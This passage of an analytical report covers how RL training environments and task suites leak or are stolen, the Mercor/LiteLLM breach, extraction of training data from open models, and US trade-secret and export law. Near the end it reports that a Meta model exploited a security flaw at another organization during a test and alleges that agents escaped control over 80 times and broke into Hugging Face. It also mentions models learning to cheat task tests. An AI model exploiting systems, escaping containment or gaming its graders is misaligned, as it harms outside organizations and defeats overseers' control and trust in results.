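| 0.5% | 27% | $1,750 |
| 0.1% | 6% | $7,700 |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | $75,000 |

Suppose the owner's model passes 2% of its attempts at a task and the thief's passes 0.1%. In 64 attempts, the owner's model has a 73% chance of at least one success. The thief's model would need about 1,290 attempts to have the same chance. Building easier tasks would then cost less than using the stolen ones.

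The simplest way around this is for the thief to take the lab's old tasks as well. Tasks the lab has dropped because its model mostly solves them may be the right difficulty for a model a generation behind, so an archive of retired tasks could be worth more to a weaker company than the current suite.

Solutions from a stronger model can also help. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave a model 256 attempts at each of a set of mathematics problems to find those it could barely solve or not solve at all. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these, then ran ordinary reinforcement learning on a wider range of problems. Across five models from three families, three rounds raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it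 by 0.5 points. *CoScale-RL* (2026) describes a similar approach, collecting more worked solutions to each problem the model can't solve until it can.

This suits a thief who is well behind, because many stronger models could serve as the teacher. It also takes very few worked solutions, for just three rounds of 20 problems. The evidence comes from mathematics, though, and a worked solution to a week-long consulting project would be much longer and harder to learn from.

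With a different training method, a model can also learn from failures. Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained on problems with no successes in eight attempts, using a method that makes the sampled wrong answers less likely without comparing them with right ones. The model still had to find the right answer by itself, so this probably works best on problems it can almost solve.

### Tasks that wear out

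Even well-matched tasks become less useful as a model trains on them repeatedly. The same team trained its Qwen model on about 7,500 mathematics problems, making 20 passes through the set. The share of training weight going to problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%. Accuracy on held-back problems levelled off at around 72% after five passes, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising.

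To avoid wasted practice, Khatri and colleagues permanently removed any problem once the model had solved it in at least 90% of attempts, which raised the limit that the model's performance approached. One good training run may therefore use up much of a stolen suite. After two years, the thief would still have useful software, but most of the original tasks would probably be too easy for its newer models.

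The thief also has limited time to use the suite. If it spends six months repairing the harness and sorting the tasks, its base model may have improved so much by then that part of the suite is no longer useful.

### A rival close behind

A rival whose model is nearly as good as the lab's avoids most of these problems. Suppose the lab's model succeeds in 30% of its attempts at a typical task and the rival's succeeds in 20%. A group of eight attempts would then include both successes and failures 94% of the time for the lab and 83% of the time for the rival. The rival could start training almost at once, without a teacher or easier tasks.

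An advanced lab that stole environments would already have the equipment to run them. Kourabi and Patel report that the infrastructure at labs such as Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, can run more than 10,000 copies of environments at once. A less advanced company would have to build similar infrastructure first. One founder told Barber and Denain that trailing labs tend to prefer fine-tuning on examples because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard. Such a lab might get more from stolen trajectories than from stolen tasks.

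A close rival gains only the difference between the stolen suite and the one it would have used instead. It already has thousands of tasks, possibly including some from the same vendors, and its chips are busy training on them. If the stolen tasks are no better than its own, it gains almost nothing. It gains most from a suite unlike any it has, such as one built from private company records. It would also learn from the tasks, without training on them, where the lab thinks its own model is weak.

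The companies best able to use a stolen suite therefore often need it least. The most worrying thief may be one with a strong base model and plenty of chips but few experts to write tasks. Some Chinese labs may fit this description, though they can also build or buy tasks. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that most Chinese labs were at an early stage of scaling up reinforcement learning, and that Alibaba's Qwen team used only about 5% as much computing power on post-training as on base models.

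### Know-how that isn't in the files

Much of the knowledge that makes a suite work is in its builders' heads. A file may contain a task's final test but not the three earlier versions that models learned to cheat, or why the lab stopped using a group of tasks. Without that history, the thief may repeat mistakes the lab has already learned to avoid.

A thief would also have to get the training right, in a field that Khatri and colleagues describe as "more art than science". Some methods that looked best in small experiments did worse in long ones, and some became unstable only after thousands of GPU-hours. In an early version of their setup, the software that generated answers and the software that updated the weights rounded numbers slightly differently. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated maximum pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61, with the same problems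 and the same grader. A thief who missed that detail would have got a worse model and might have wrongly blamed the tasks.

But Khatri and colleagues published the fix with the rest of their method, so anyone can now use it without repeating the 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. Know-how about general training methods reaches the open literature fairly quickly, but know-how about a particular suite does not, because outsiders have no reason to study tasks they cannot see. Know-how about the suite is therefore the more lasting barrier for a thief, though a good team can recover some of it by running the tasks and reading the failures, as Mercor's team did when it repaired its harness.

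It is hard to tell how much long experience matters. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) reports that technical postings at six Chinese companies asked for an average of 1.6 years of experience, compared with 5.5 at leading American labs. Among postings that gave an explicit figure, the Chinese average was 3.4 years. The gap could mean that Chinese companies have fewer people with the judgement that comes from experience, but Wu and colleagues attribute part of it to government pressure to recruit on campus and to founders who value ability over experience. These companies have also built some of the best open-weight models with such teams, so a lack of veterans would probably slow a thief down rather than stop one.

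## How training material leaks and what security can do

These obstacles matter only once a thief has the files. Training material is usually easier to steal than weights, mainly because many more people have to read it.

### People, firms and machines

Researchers and customers can use a model by sending requests and getting answers back, without reading its weights, so a lab can let only a few engineers and programs copy them. It can't keep the weights in one place, though, because every data centre that serves customers needs a copy. RAND's security levels for AI labs are about protecting the weights, which RAND called the "crown jewels" of a lab's work.

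People have to read training material at every stage. Mercor needed 256 professionals for one set of simulated companies. Reviewers check the tasks, engineers connect them to the harness, and researchers read failed attempts to find out whether the model or the task caused the failure. If a vendor sells a suite to several labs, each lab has a copy. During training, each attempt also copies the environment's files into a new sandbox, and a large lab may run thousands of sandboxes at once.

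Some of the text reaches rival labs through ordinary work. Mercor's experts tried out draft tasks on leading models, and some contractors may secretly use a language model to do their work. Either way, the company that runs the model receives the task. A contract may forbid the company from training on it, but the task's owner cannot easily check.

### Five gigabytes of text

Labs can slow the theft of weights by limiting how much data leaves their networks, but this works less well for text because it takes up much less space. As a rough illustration, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte. 100,000 prompts and graders, at 50 kilobytes each, take up about 5 gigabytes, or 1/200 as much.

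If the lab lets no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave its network, smuggling out the weights would take 100 days, which would give the lab time to notice, but smuggling out the text would take only half a day. The lab would have to cap outgoing data at 50 megabytes a day to make the text take as long as the weights, and ordinary work could easily exceed that.

| Asset | Illustrative size | People who need to see the contents | Where copies sit |
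|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 terabyte | Almost nobody | Training clusters and every data centre that serves customers |
| 100,000 prompts and graders | 5 gigabytes | Task writers, reviewers, vendors' engineers, the lab's researchers | Writers' laptops, vendors' servers, the lab's training system |
| 10,000 environment images at 1 gigabyte each | 10 terabytes | Vendors' developers, the lab's engineers | Vendors' servers and the machines that run sandboxes |
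| 1 million trajectories of 500,000 tokens each | 2 terabytes | Researchers looking for reward hacking | The lab's storage, sometimes a supplier's |

An environment image is the packaged copy of the software that a sandbox starts from. A large set of images can be bigger than the model's weights, so limits on outgoing data protect it. But many tasks can share an image. SWE-smith's 50,137 tasks come from 128 projects, whose images would take up 128 gigabytes at one gigabyte each. A thief can also rebuild some images from text alone, because a pipeline like SWE-rebench's stores short recipes for installing public software. A simulated company built from private records would be much harder to rebuild.

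### The Mercor breach

The best-known theft from a maker of training material began with an attack on LiteLLM, a free library that developers use to connect their programs to AI services. In late March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in the library. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the group had earlier compromised a security scanner, which gave it the login details of a LiteLLM maintainer. It then published two poisoned versions of the library. These were available for only about 40 minutes, but any computer that installed one could send its passwords and access keys to the attackers.

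Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, and SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) described it as the first organization to publicly acknowledge being hit by the campaign. Mercor also said that it had contained the incident and that outside investigators were working on it (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

Everything else about the stolen data comes from less reliable sources. A second group, the extortion gang Lapsus$, said it had taken about 4 terabytes. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that the gang claimed hundreds of gigabytes. The Next Web reports the 4 terabytes as fact, but TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) notes that Mercor had not validated the figure.

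The claimed haul consisted of 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly 3 terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. Training material isn't listed separately, but 5 gigabytes of prompts and graders would be only about 0.1% of the total and could easily be part of the source code. The samples that Lapsus$ published appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan also mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects.

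Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects but investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was also investigating but had not commented publicly on its exposure. The labs had reason to worry even if no finished tasks had leaked, because Mercor's files might show how each customer selects and labels data. By July, Dina described Meta as a customer lost to the breach, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still on Mercor's customer list. Mercor was by then in early talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation before the breach, and said it had at least one offer at that price.

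Nobody has publicly shown that another developer trained a model on anything taken from Mercor. Kannegieter expects companies that trail the leading labs, especially Chinese ones, to try to get the data. *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, where he makes this prediction, offers no evidence that any did and says it is unclear how much training data leaked. The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance, because a company that had trained on stolen tasks would hide it and an outsider would struggle to tell.

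The hackers allegedly asked $1 million for non-exclusive use of the data. Kannegieter considers this a bargain, since Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. The low price could equally mean that the hackers doubted they had much that an AI developer would want.

The people with the clearest losses are Mercor's contractors. The first class action, filed on 1 April, alleged that Mercor's poor security had exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft. At least seven such suits had followed by 23 April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. They allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers. If the screenshots were exposed, training material may have leaked too, because a screenshot of someone writing a task may show the task.

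### Suppliers, contractors and staff

Suppliers can also leak records of what models do. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, found in October 2026 that someone had misused its internal credentials. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, reports that Cursor, which makes coding software, traced an incident of its own to this misuse. An access key that Cursor had given Fireworks opened a store of coding agents' trajectories. Some of these contained further passwords, which led to a tampered software extension. Stores of trajectories need protection both because they can contain passwords and because they are useful for training models.

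Each contractor typically works on a few projects and so sees less than a lab's own researchers. But there are many contractors, they often work from home, and a vendor can't stop them from photographing a screen. Contractors who write tasks for one lab may later write for another and reuse their best ideas without copying a file.

A departing researcher could take far more. The 5 gigabytes in the example would fit on a memory stick, or upload in about seven minutes at 100 megabits a second, while the weights would take 22 hours to upload. A lab can block memory sticks and watch for unusual uploads, but researchers who debug tasks have good reasons to open many of them, so the early stages of a theft may look like normal work.

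### Getting training data back out of a model

A thief may be able to recover training data from a model without access to the original files. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) recovered training examples with a simple method. Chat models learn during post-training that special markers separate the user's messages from their own. The team gave a model only the marker that opens a user's message and let it continue. The model generated both a question and an answer, and many of the results closely resembled its post-training data.

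The copies were rarely exact. OLMo 2, an open model with published training data, produced an arithmetic question that differed from a real training example only in its incorrect answer options. A character-by-character comparison gave a similarity of 0.70, below the usual threshold for counting an example as memorized, while a comparison of meaning gave 0.99. The team estimates that character matching misses at least 90% of what can be extracted.

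For someone who wants to train a model, a near copy can be as useful as the original. The team fine-tuned a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 extracted examples and compared it with one trained on the original set of 939,000:

| Test | Original data | Extracted data |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.8% | 78.5% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 20.8% | 17.1% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2% | 60.5% |
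| Following instructions (IFE) | 66.2% | 50.3% |

The extracted data did about as well on most of the eight tests in the full comparison. The team thinks the large drop in instruction following came from having too few examples of that kind.

Reinforcement-learning problems leaked too, sometimes word for word. This was unexpected, because reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of what the model writes, not of the question it receives. But after training, the probability of the model generating some questions rose from about 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000. Barbero and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, extracted the same number from the trained model, and used them to train a fresh copy of the base model. The two trained models scored about the same on four mathematics tests. The extracted problems may not fully explain this result, because a related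 Qwen model improves at mathematics even with random rewards. Training a third copy on unrelated free problems would have shown how much the extracted ones contributed.

The method works only on open-weight models, because companies that keep their weights private add the markers themselves. Barbero and colleagues think a user might be able to imitate the markers, but they did not try it. Models were also more likely to reproduce examples that resembled data from earlier in their training, or that appeared in many versions. If this pattern holds more widely, an unusual task written by a specialist would be harder to recover than a standard algebra problem. The method also could not recover a whole environment, because the hidden tests never enter the model's context, and other files enter it only when the model opens them.

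Models trained on private company records may also leak personal data. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) examines whether models reveal the email addresses of employees at Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose messages became public, and links reinforcement learning on harmless facts to more leakage. A lab that trains on an archive like Spirit Airlines' therefore has both privacy and commercial reasons to test what its model will repeat.

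### Saved attempts can replace the tasks

Labs may be less careful with the attempts a model makes during training than with the tasks, since many developers discard the attempts after each update. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (Sheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows that these attempts can contain nearly everything the model learned. The researchers saved the attempts from 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to predict the saved text, including the wrong answers, with no scores and no grader. One pass in the original order closely reproduced the original model's progress. On four tests, the average gap between the two models ranged from 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points.

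Attempts from late in training matter most. When the team used the same data in reverse order, the model's score on a mathematics test rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as it reached the earliest attempts. Training on the last batch alone was often enough to nearly match the fully trained model. On a set of logic puzzles, the base model was 71.9 points behind the fully trained one, and repeated training on the last batch, 0.1% of the data, reduced the gap to 0.9 points. A much smaller model needed the last 50 batches to get that close on school mathematics.

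In the mathematics run, the final batch contained 4,096 attempts. Even if each were 500,000 tokens long, as Mechanize forecast for long tasks, the whole batch would take up only about 8 gigabytes. A thief with that file could train a model without environments or graders, and with much less computing power. The experiments used models of up to 4 billion parameters and short problems, so the result may not hold for frontier models and week-long office projects. Training on the attempts also worked best from the same starting model, although the team found that one model's attempts could train another.

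The obvious precaution is to delete late attempts soon after use, or to guard them as closely as the weights. But a lab may want to keep old attempts in case it has to restart a collapsed training run, as Microsoft AI did, and researchers need records to find reward hacking.

### What the defences cost

A lab can't lock up everything, so it has to decide what is most sensitive. The SL5 project, named after the highest of RAND's security levels, has a scheme for this called SenL. As luiscosio, who worked on it, explained on the forum Hacker News, a lab labels each asset, including weights, training data and evaluation sets, by how much harm its loss could do. The label determines who may open the asset, where it can run, what the lab logs, and whether two people must approve an action. SenL has five levels, with stricter vetting and monitoring at the top.

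SenL at least puts training data on the list of things to protect. The full standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, is extremely demanding because it aims to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that leading labs don't meet it and probably won't before AI can automate AI research. Securing training material also trades off directly against its quality. Mercor's team found the faults in its harness by reading failed attempts, and Anthropic found bad environments by reviewing them in bulk. If researchers need two signatures to open a task, they will open fewer tasks and miss more faults.

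Dividing a suite into compartments, so that nobody can open all of it, gives limited protection. If a lab split 100,000 tasks evenly among 20 teams, a dishonest employee could take only 5,000 of them. Those would still be worth stealing, since Mercor measured its gains with 1,928 tasks and Surge AI with 1,000. Compartments small enough to be useless to a thief would make it hard for anyone to notice the same fault in several places. Compartments of any size also do nothing against an attacker who breaks into the training system, which needs access to every task.

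Building environments in-house removes the risk that one breach at a vendor exposes several labs at once. The lab then has to do the recruiting and quality control that vendors find difficult, and it will probably still hire contractors. Internal projects can also leak, even if the data never leaves the company. In April 2026, Meta began recording detailed workplace activity to train its models. It paused the programme in June after employees' data became visible across the company, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026).

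A vendor can also host its environments instead of delivering them. The lab's model connects over the network, sends its actions, and receives only the results and a score. This protects the vendor's software and graders from a dishonest buyer or a break-in at the lab. But the lab still sees the prompts and can save every attempt, and Sheng and colleagues' result suggests that the attempts may be all a copier needs. Hosting also lets the vendor observe the lab's unreleased model. If the lab can't inspect the graders, it will have more trouble finding out why a model is getting suspiciously high scores. Training also stops whenever the vendor's servers go down.

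Ordinary security measures might have done more against the breaches of 2026. David advises companies to restrict what each supplier's key can access, send suppliers as little data as possible, and practise cutting off a supplier quickly. Waiting a day before installing new versions of free software would have avoided the poisoned copies of LiteLLM, but it would also delay urgent fixes. Kannegieter goes further and wants the US government to give data companies the kind of threat intelligence and testing that the National Security Agency offers defence contractors. That would help against foreign intelligence services, which a startup can't be expected to resist alone.

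Marking tasks might let an owner find out whether a rival has used stolen ones, which none of these measures does. The owner plants invented details in some tasks, such as a fictional tax rule, and later tests a rival's model for signs of them. It should also keep some similar inventions that it never uses, to measure how often such signs appear by chance. Barbero and colleagues found that training makes some questions far more probable, which suggests that this could work, at least on open-weight models, where anyone can measure those probabilities.

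If the owner marks 1% of its tasks, a thief who takes 2,000 of them will get about 20 marked ones. If each has a 10% chance of leaving a detectable trace in the thief's model, the owner has about an 88% chance of finding at least one. Marking tasks takes little work, but a thief can rewrite them, and a mark exposes the theft only after the thief has trained a model. The marked tasks must also be good enough to train on, or the owner's own model will learn errors from them, such as false tax rules.

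### Cyber and biological tasks

A stolen suite of hacking tasks may be dangerous immediately, whereas a suite of office tasks is worthless until someone trains a model on it. The answer key to a hacking task can contain a working attack, which a criminal could use without owning a model if the flaw it exploits is still unpatched. A rubric for a biology task can similarly reveal which steps an expert considers essential. In these fields, the answers, graders and successful attempts need more protection than the prompts.

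The case for stricter rules also depends on who a theft harms. When a rival copies a consulting suite, the owner bears most of the loss and can decide how much to spend to prevent it. If a stolen suite helps someone attack hospitals or make a pathogen, most of the harm falls on people who had no say in the lab's security budget. A lab that considers only its own losses will spend too little, which is a reason for governments to set a minimum standard.

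These suites need containment as well as secrecy, because the model practising on them can do damage itself. *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that one of Meta's models exploited a security flaw at another organization during a test. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over allegedly unsafe testing. *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports allegations that agents escaped control more than 80 times and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. A thief who ran stolen hacking environments in a weaker sandbox could accidentally cause similar incidents.

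Few outside companies have the skills to test models, so sensitive material from several labs may end up in one place. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the incidents at the three labs involved the same testing company. But a rule that kept such material inside each lab would also keep out the independent testers who might notice that a model had become dangerous. It would be better for those testers to work on isolated machines that the lab controls, without taking copies away.

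The strictest handling makes sense for unpublished software flaws, working attacks and expert answers that would help someone cause mass harm. Other tasks in these fields don't need it. Many hacking exercises use flaws that software makers fixed years ago and that anyone can look up, and a biology task may ask only for textbook knowledge. Heavy restrictions on such tasks would slow defensive research while withholding little that an attacker could not already find.

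## Lawful sales, trade secrets and export rules

A rival could buy similar material from a lab's own suppliers even if the lab's security were perfect. American vendors sell to Chinese labs as well as to OpenAI and Anthropic, and US law mostly allows this.

### What Chinese labs buy

On 5 August 2026, Forbes published an estimate that China's six largest AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data vendors. According to *The $500M Side Door*, a Roko's Basilisk newsletter article about the Forbes report, the figure came from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who relied on estimates of the market's size from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It is therefore a second-hand estimate. EconoTimes adds that it covers data labelling in general, so spending on environments must be lower.

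Figures for individual vendors allow a rough check. According to Roko's Basilisk, Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese labs, and AfterQuery, another American vendor, has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. At Mercor's average revenue for the first half of 2026, 2% is about $6 million a quarter, or $25 million a year. The two companies would account for about $75 million, leaving $425 million for Surge AI and other vendors.

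Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a Chinese news report on the country's data industry, also gives a lower estimate. It puts China's core budget for advanced training data at 1 billion to 2 billion yuan, or less than $300 million at seven yuan to the dollar. Both estimates could be right if much of the $500 million pays for simpler labelling.

Chinese labs seem to know what data they want. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Tencent had a list ready of data it wanted to buy, including data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI. Vendors often sell such customers ready-made datasets, which they produce for several buyers using methods developed on custom projects for American labs. Forbes reported that ready-made data may shorten the time Chinese labs spend testing ways to train. The same time saving would be the main benefit to a well-funded thief.

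ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, published the most detailed investigation on 11 November 2026. According to EconoTimes's summary, it linked nine companies to work for Chinese labs: Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. The kind of work and the strength of the evidence varied, and ChinaTalk did not establish that all nine had sold environments. Its most specific finding, based on data it had reviewed, was that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier described messages that pointed to a deal between Mercor and an Alibaba employee, but did not identify the product.

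ChinaTalk also warned that environments for cybersecurity or biology could have dangerous uses. It did not establish that any reported sale covered those fields, and it cautioned that coding tasks alone may not teach a model to hack. Tencent's list shows that at least one lab wanted cybersecurity data, but not that anyone supplied it.

The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese model developers as customers. The report cites two people who know of the plan.

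The sales led to a public quarrel in early December. Куликова writes in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, a Russian news report, that founders of Micro1 and Scale AI criticized Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, denied that the company was helping those customers copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. He confirmed that Mercor has Chinese customers but said they bring in less than 1% of its revenue. Forbes reported a share at least twice as large, though the two figures may cover different periods. Micro1 competes with Mercor and bid against it for Spirit Airlines' records, so it stands to gain if American labs come to distrust Mercor.

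The accusation could describe a lawful sale or an unlawful one. If Mercor resold tasks that OpenAI had bought exclusively, it would be breaking a contract and perhaps taking a trade secret. If it sold Alibaba a suite that OpenAI had bought without exclusive rights, it would be selling its own property. Writing new tasks for Alibaba with the experts and methods it had used for OpenAI would usually be lawful too, although a competitor would then benefit from some of what OpenAI had paid Mercor to learn.

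### What counts as a trade secret

The main federal law is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Its definition of a trade secret covers almost any kind of business or technical information, including code and compilations of data, on three conditions:

- The information is secret, meaning that competitors don't generally know it and cannot easily find it out by lawful means.
- It has economic value because it is secret.
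- The owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The owner can sue someone who takes the secret by improper means, such as theft or bribery, or who uses it knowing it was taken that way. The Act does not stop a competitor from working out the same information independently or by taking apart a product it obtained lawfully.

Most training material can meet these conditions, but each kind has a weak point:

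| Material | What could qualify | What could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Source code and private company records | A competitor builds its own copy of the same public website |
| Tasks and graders | Unpublished prompts, answers, tests and rubrics | The owner publishes them, or lets writers keep copies without a duty of secrecy |
| Reward model | Its weights and preference data | The owner releases the weights |
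| Curated dataset | The selection, even if every item in it is public | A published pipeline produces much the same selection |
| Data-generation pipeline | Unpublished filters and records of what failed | Published reports describe the same steps |
| Engineer's know-how | A specific recipe or setting | It is part of the engineer's general skill |

A suite can remain a trade secret after its vendor sells it to several labs if each buyer agrees to keep it confidential. Software companies license secret source code to many customers in the same way. But if most leading labs had the suite, a defendant could argue that it was generally known in the industry. Each sale also adds a place it could leak from.

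Trade-secret law gives a lab little protection against the vendor. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the vendor still owns a suite it has sold non-exclusively and may sell it to anyone, including a Chinese lab. To prevent this, an American lab has to buy exclusive rights, at four or five times the price, or make the tasks itself. Even exclusive rights don't cover new tasks that teach the same skills.

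The third condition matters most when thousands of contractors write tasks at home. Courts require only reasonable care, so a break-in like the one at Mercor would not automatically end trade secret protection. A vendor that had no confidentiality agreements, or gave every contractor access to every project, would have a much weaker case.

Barbero's team recovered training examples from open-weight models by letting them generate text. If a court treated this as reverse engineering a lawfully obtained product, the developer would probably have no trade-secret claim over the recovered examples, although its licence might forbid the practice. A developer that wants to keep its tasks secret should therefore check what training data the model will reproduce before releasing the weights.

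### Three cases about taking files

In September 2025, Scale AI sued Mercor and a former Scale employee who had joined Mercor. Scale alleged that the employee had taken more than 100 confidential documents, many about its strategies for particular customers, and had tried to win one of Scale's largest customers for Mercor. Mercor said that the employee had old files in a personal online drive and that Mercor had never opened them. The complaint centred on customers rather than tasks, and knowing what a lab wants to buy may be worth more to a data vendor than any one dataset.

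The same month, xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired its employees to obtain source code and other secrets. A federal judge in California dismissed that version of the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to file another. The judge found that xAI had alleged misconduct by its former employees but not enough by OpenAI itself, such as encouraging them to take the files or using what they took. A lab that suspected a rival of training on its tasks would face the same difficulty. It might prove that an engineer had copied the tasks, but the evidence of use would be inside the rival's training system. If the lab had planted details in the tasks, finding them in the rival's model would help show use.

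The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows that prosecutors can win convictions for stealing AI trade secrets when the evidence is good. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. He had taken thousands of pages about the chips, networks and software in Google's AI data centres while working with two Chinese technology companies. Prosecutors said that he pasted text from Google's files into a notes program on a work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A researcher could take prompts and rubrics the same way, since they are also text.

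A conviction punishes the person who took the files but does not remove what a model has learned from them. An American court also has little power over a foreign lab with no staff or assets in the United States. Trade-secret law probably works best as a deterrent to employees, vendors and American competitors, who have more to lose.

### What US rules cover now

Stopping these sales would take a new rule, since they are generally lawful. In February 2024, President Biden issued an executive order on sales of Americans' sensitive data to countries including China. The Justice Department implemented it through a regulation, the Data Security Program, which has been in force since April 2025. A data broker that sells Americans' location or genetic data in bulk to a Chinese company can face civil or criminal penalties.

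Dagher points out that section 202.249 of the regulation excludes "data that does not relate to an individual", including trade secrets. A coding task, a simulated retailer or a rubric for legal memos therefore falls outside the regulation. An archive of a real company's records might be covered, because the regulation applies, for example, to health or financial data on more than 10,000 Americans, even if the seller has removed their names. A vendor that built an environment from such records could need to check the regulation before selling the environment to a Chinese lab.

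Export controls on AI have focused on chips and model weights rather than the tasks used to train models. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May it said it would not enforce the rule. Separate controls on certain hacking tools and on technology for dangerous pathogens may cover some cybersecurity and biology training tasks. According to Roko's Basilisk, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several bills in 2026 that would tighten export limits on chips.

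Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chairman of that committee, has suggested using government contracts instead. King (2026), in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, quotes him as saying that a company that wants government business should not help a "Pentagon-designated Chinese military company build better AI". Surge AI has listed the US Army and Air Force as customers, and Mercor told its staff in July that it had won a federal contract. A contract condition would avoid most of the legal problems of a ban on sales, but it would not affect vendors that don't want government work.

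### Dagher's proposed ban

Dagher wants the president to sign a new executive order declaring that supplying AI development services to countries such as China is a national security emergency. The Justice Department would then write a rule for the Data Security Program with these main parts:

- Vendors could not sell directly to Chinese AI developers on a government list.
- Before selling to anyone else, a vendor would have to find out who really owns the customer and what the data will train. It would be liable if it ignored obvious warning signs.
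- The rule would list the kinds of data it covers, from expert-written reasoning traces to reinforcement-learning environments. Officials would update this list and the list of developers.
- Environments and datasets open to the general public would be exempt.

The exemption protects open research, but it also limits what the ban could achieve. A Chinese lab could still use Prime Intellect's Environments Hub, NVIDIA's NeMo Gym, the coding datasets and Mercor's 33 published worlds. The ban would be most useful in fields where private suites are much better than free ones.

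### The legal obstacle and the ready-made dataset

The order would rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict foreign transactions during an emergency. A 1988 change known as the Berman Amendment prevents the president from using these powers to block trade in "informational materials", such as books, films and news. In 2020, two federal judges relied partly on the amendment to stop the Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok.

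Dagher proposes regulating the service of making data to a customer's specifications. This has some support in existing practice. US sanctions rules have long treated finished works differently from works that did not yet exist when the parties made their deal. The Data Security Program also treats only expressive material as informational, which excludes technical or functional data. A simulated database with a test program would probably count as functional, while a collection of essays in which doctors explain their diagnoses seems closer to expressive material, such as a book.

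However, this answer doesn't settle the status of ready-made datasets, which fall between the service Dagher wants to ban and the public data Dagher would exempt. A ready-made dataset is complete before the Chinese customer orders it and isn't built to anyone's specifications, but it isn't open to the public either. Vendors reportedly offer such datasets to Chinese labs, so much of the present trade could continue if the rule left them out. If the rule included them, it would be harder to defend in court. Congress could settle the matter by changing the amendment, but an executive order cannot.

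The First Amendment raises a related problem. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated the sale of pharmacy records as speech and struck down a Vermont law restricting it. But in January 2025 the Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, largely because of concern about China's access to Americans' data. Dagher's rule would be easier to defend if the government could show that particular kinds of data pose a security risk. That evidence is thin for office tasks, since nobody has shown that purchases from American vendors gave a Chinese lab its abilities.

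### Whether a ban would work

Another objection is that data is hard to control because a vendor can send it anywhere in minutes. Dagher replies that data vendors have only a handful of well-known customers, so checking them is far easier than it would be for a company that serves millions of people. Whistleblowers could also collect 10% to 30% of the penalty, and each of the large vendors has tens of thousands of contractors who might report a violation. Relying on contractors may be optimistic, since those who write tasks often have no way of knowing who will buy them. But salespeople and engineers would know, and a large American vendor would probably not risk criminal charges for 1% or 2% of its revenue.

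Chinese labs could still buy the data from vendors outside the United States. Palazzolo of The Information writes that Appen, an Australian company and one of the oldest in the industry, increasingly serves Chinese model builders. A foreign vendor could also hire American lawyers and doctors directly. To prevent that, the US government would have to restrict what individual professionals may write for foreign clients, a much greater intrusion than telling Mercor not to sell to Tencent.

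Chinese labs could also respond to a ban on sales by copying American models. Dagher cites the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for the view that these labs harvest the outputs of US models partly because China's data industry is immature. According to Huxiu, ByteDance now buys so much data partly because it has a policy of not distilling other companies' models. A ban without better protection against distillation might therefore replace paid purchases with unpaid copying.

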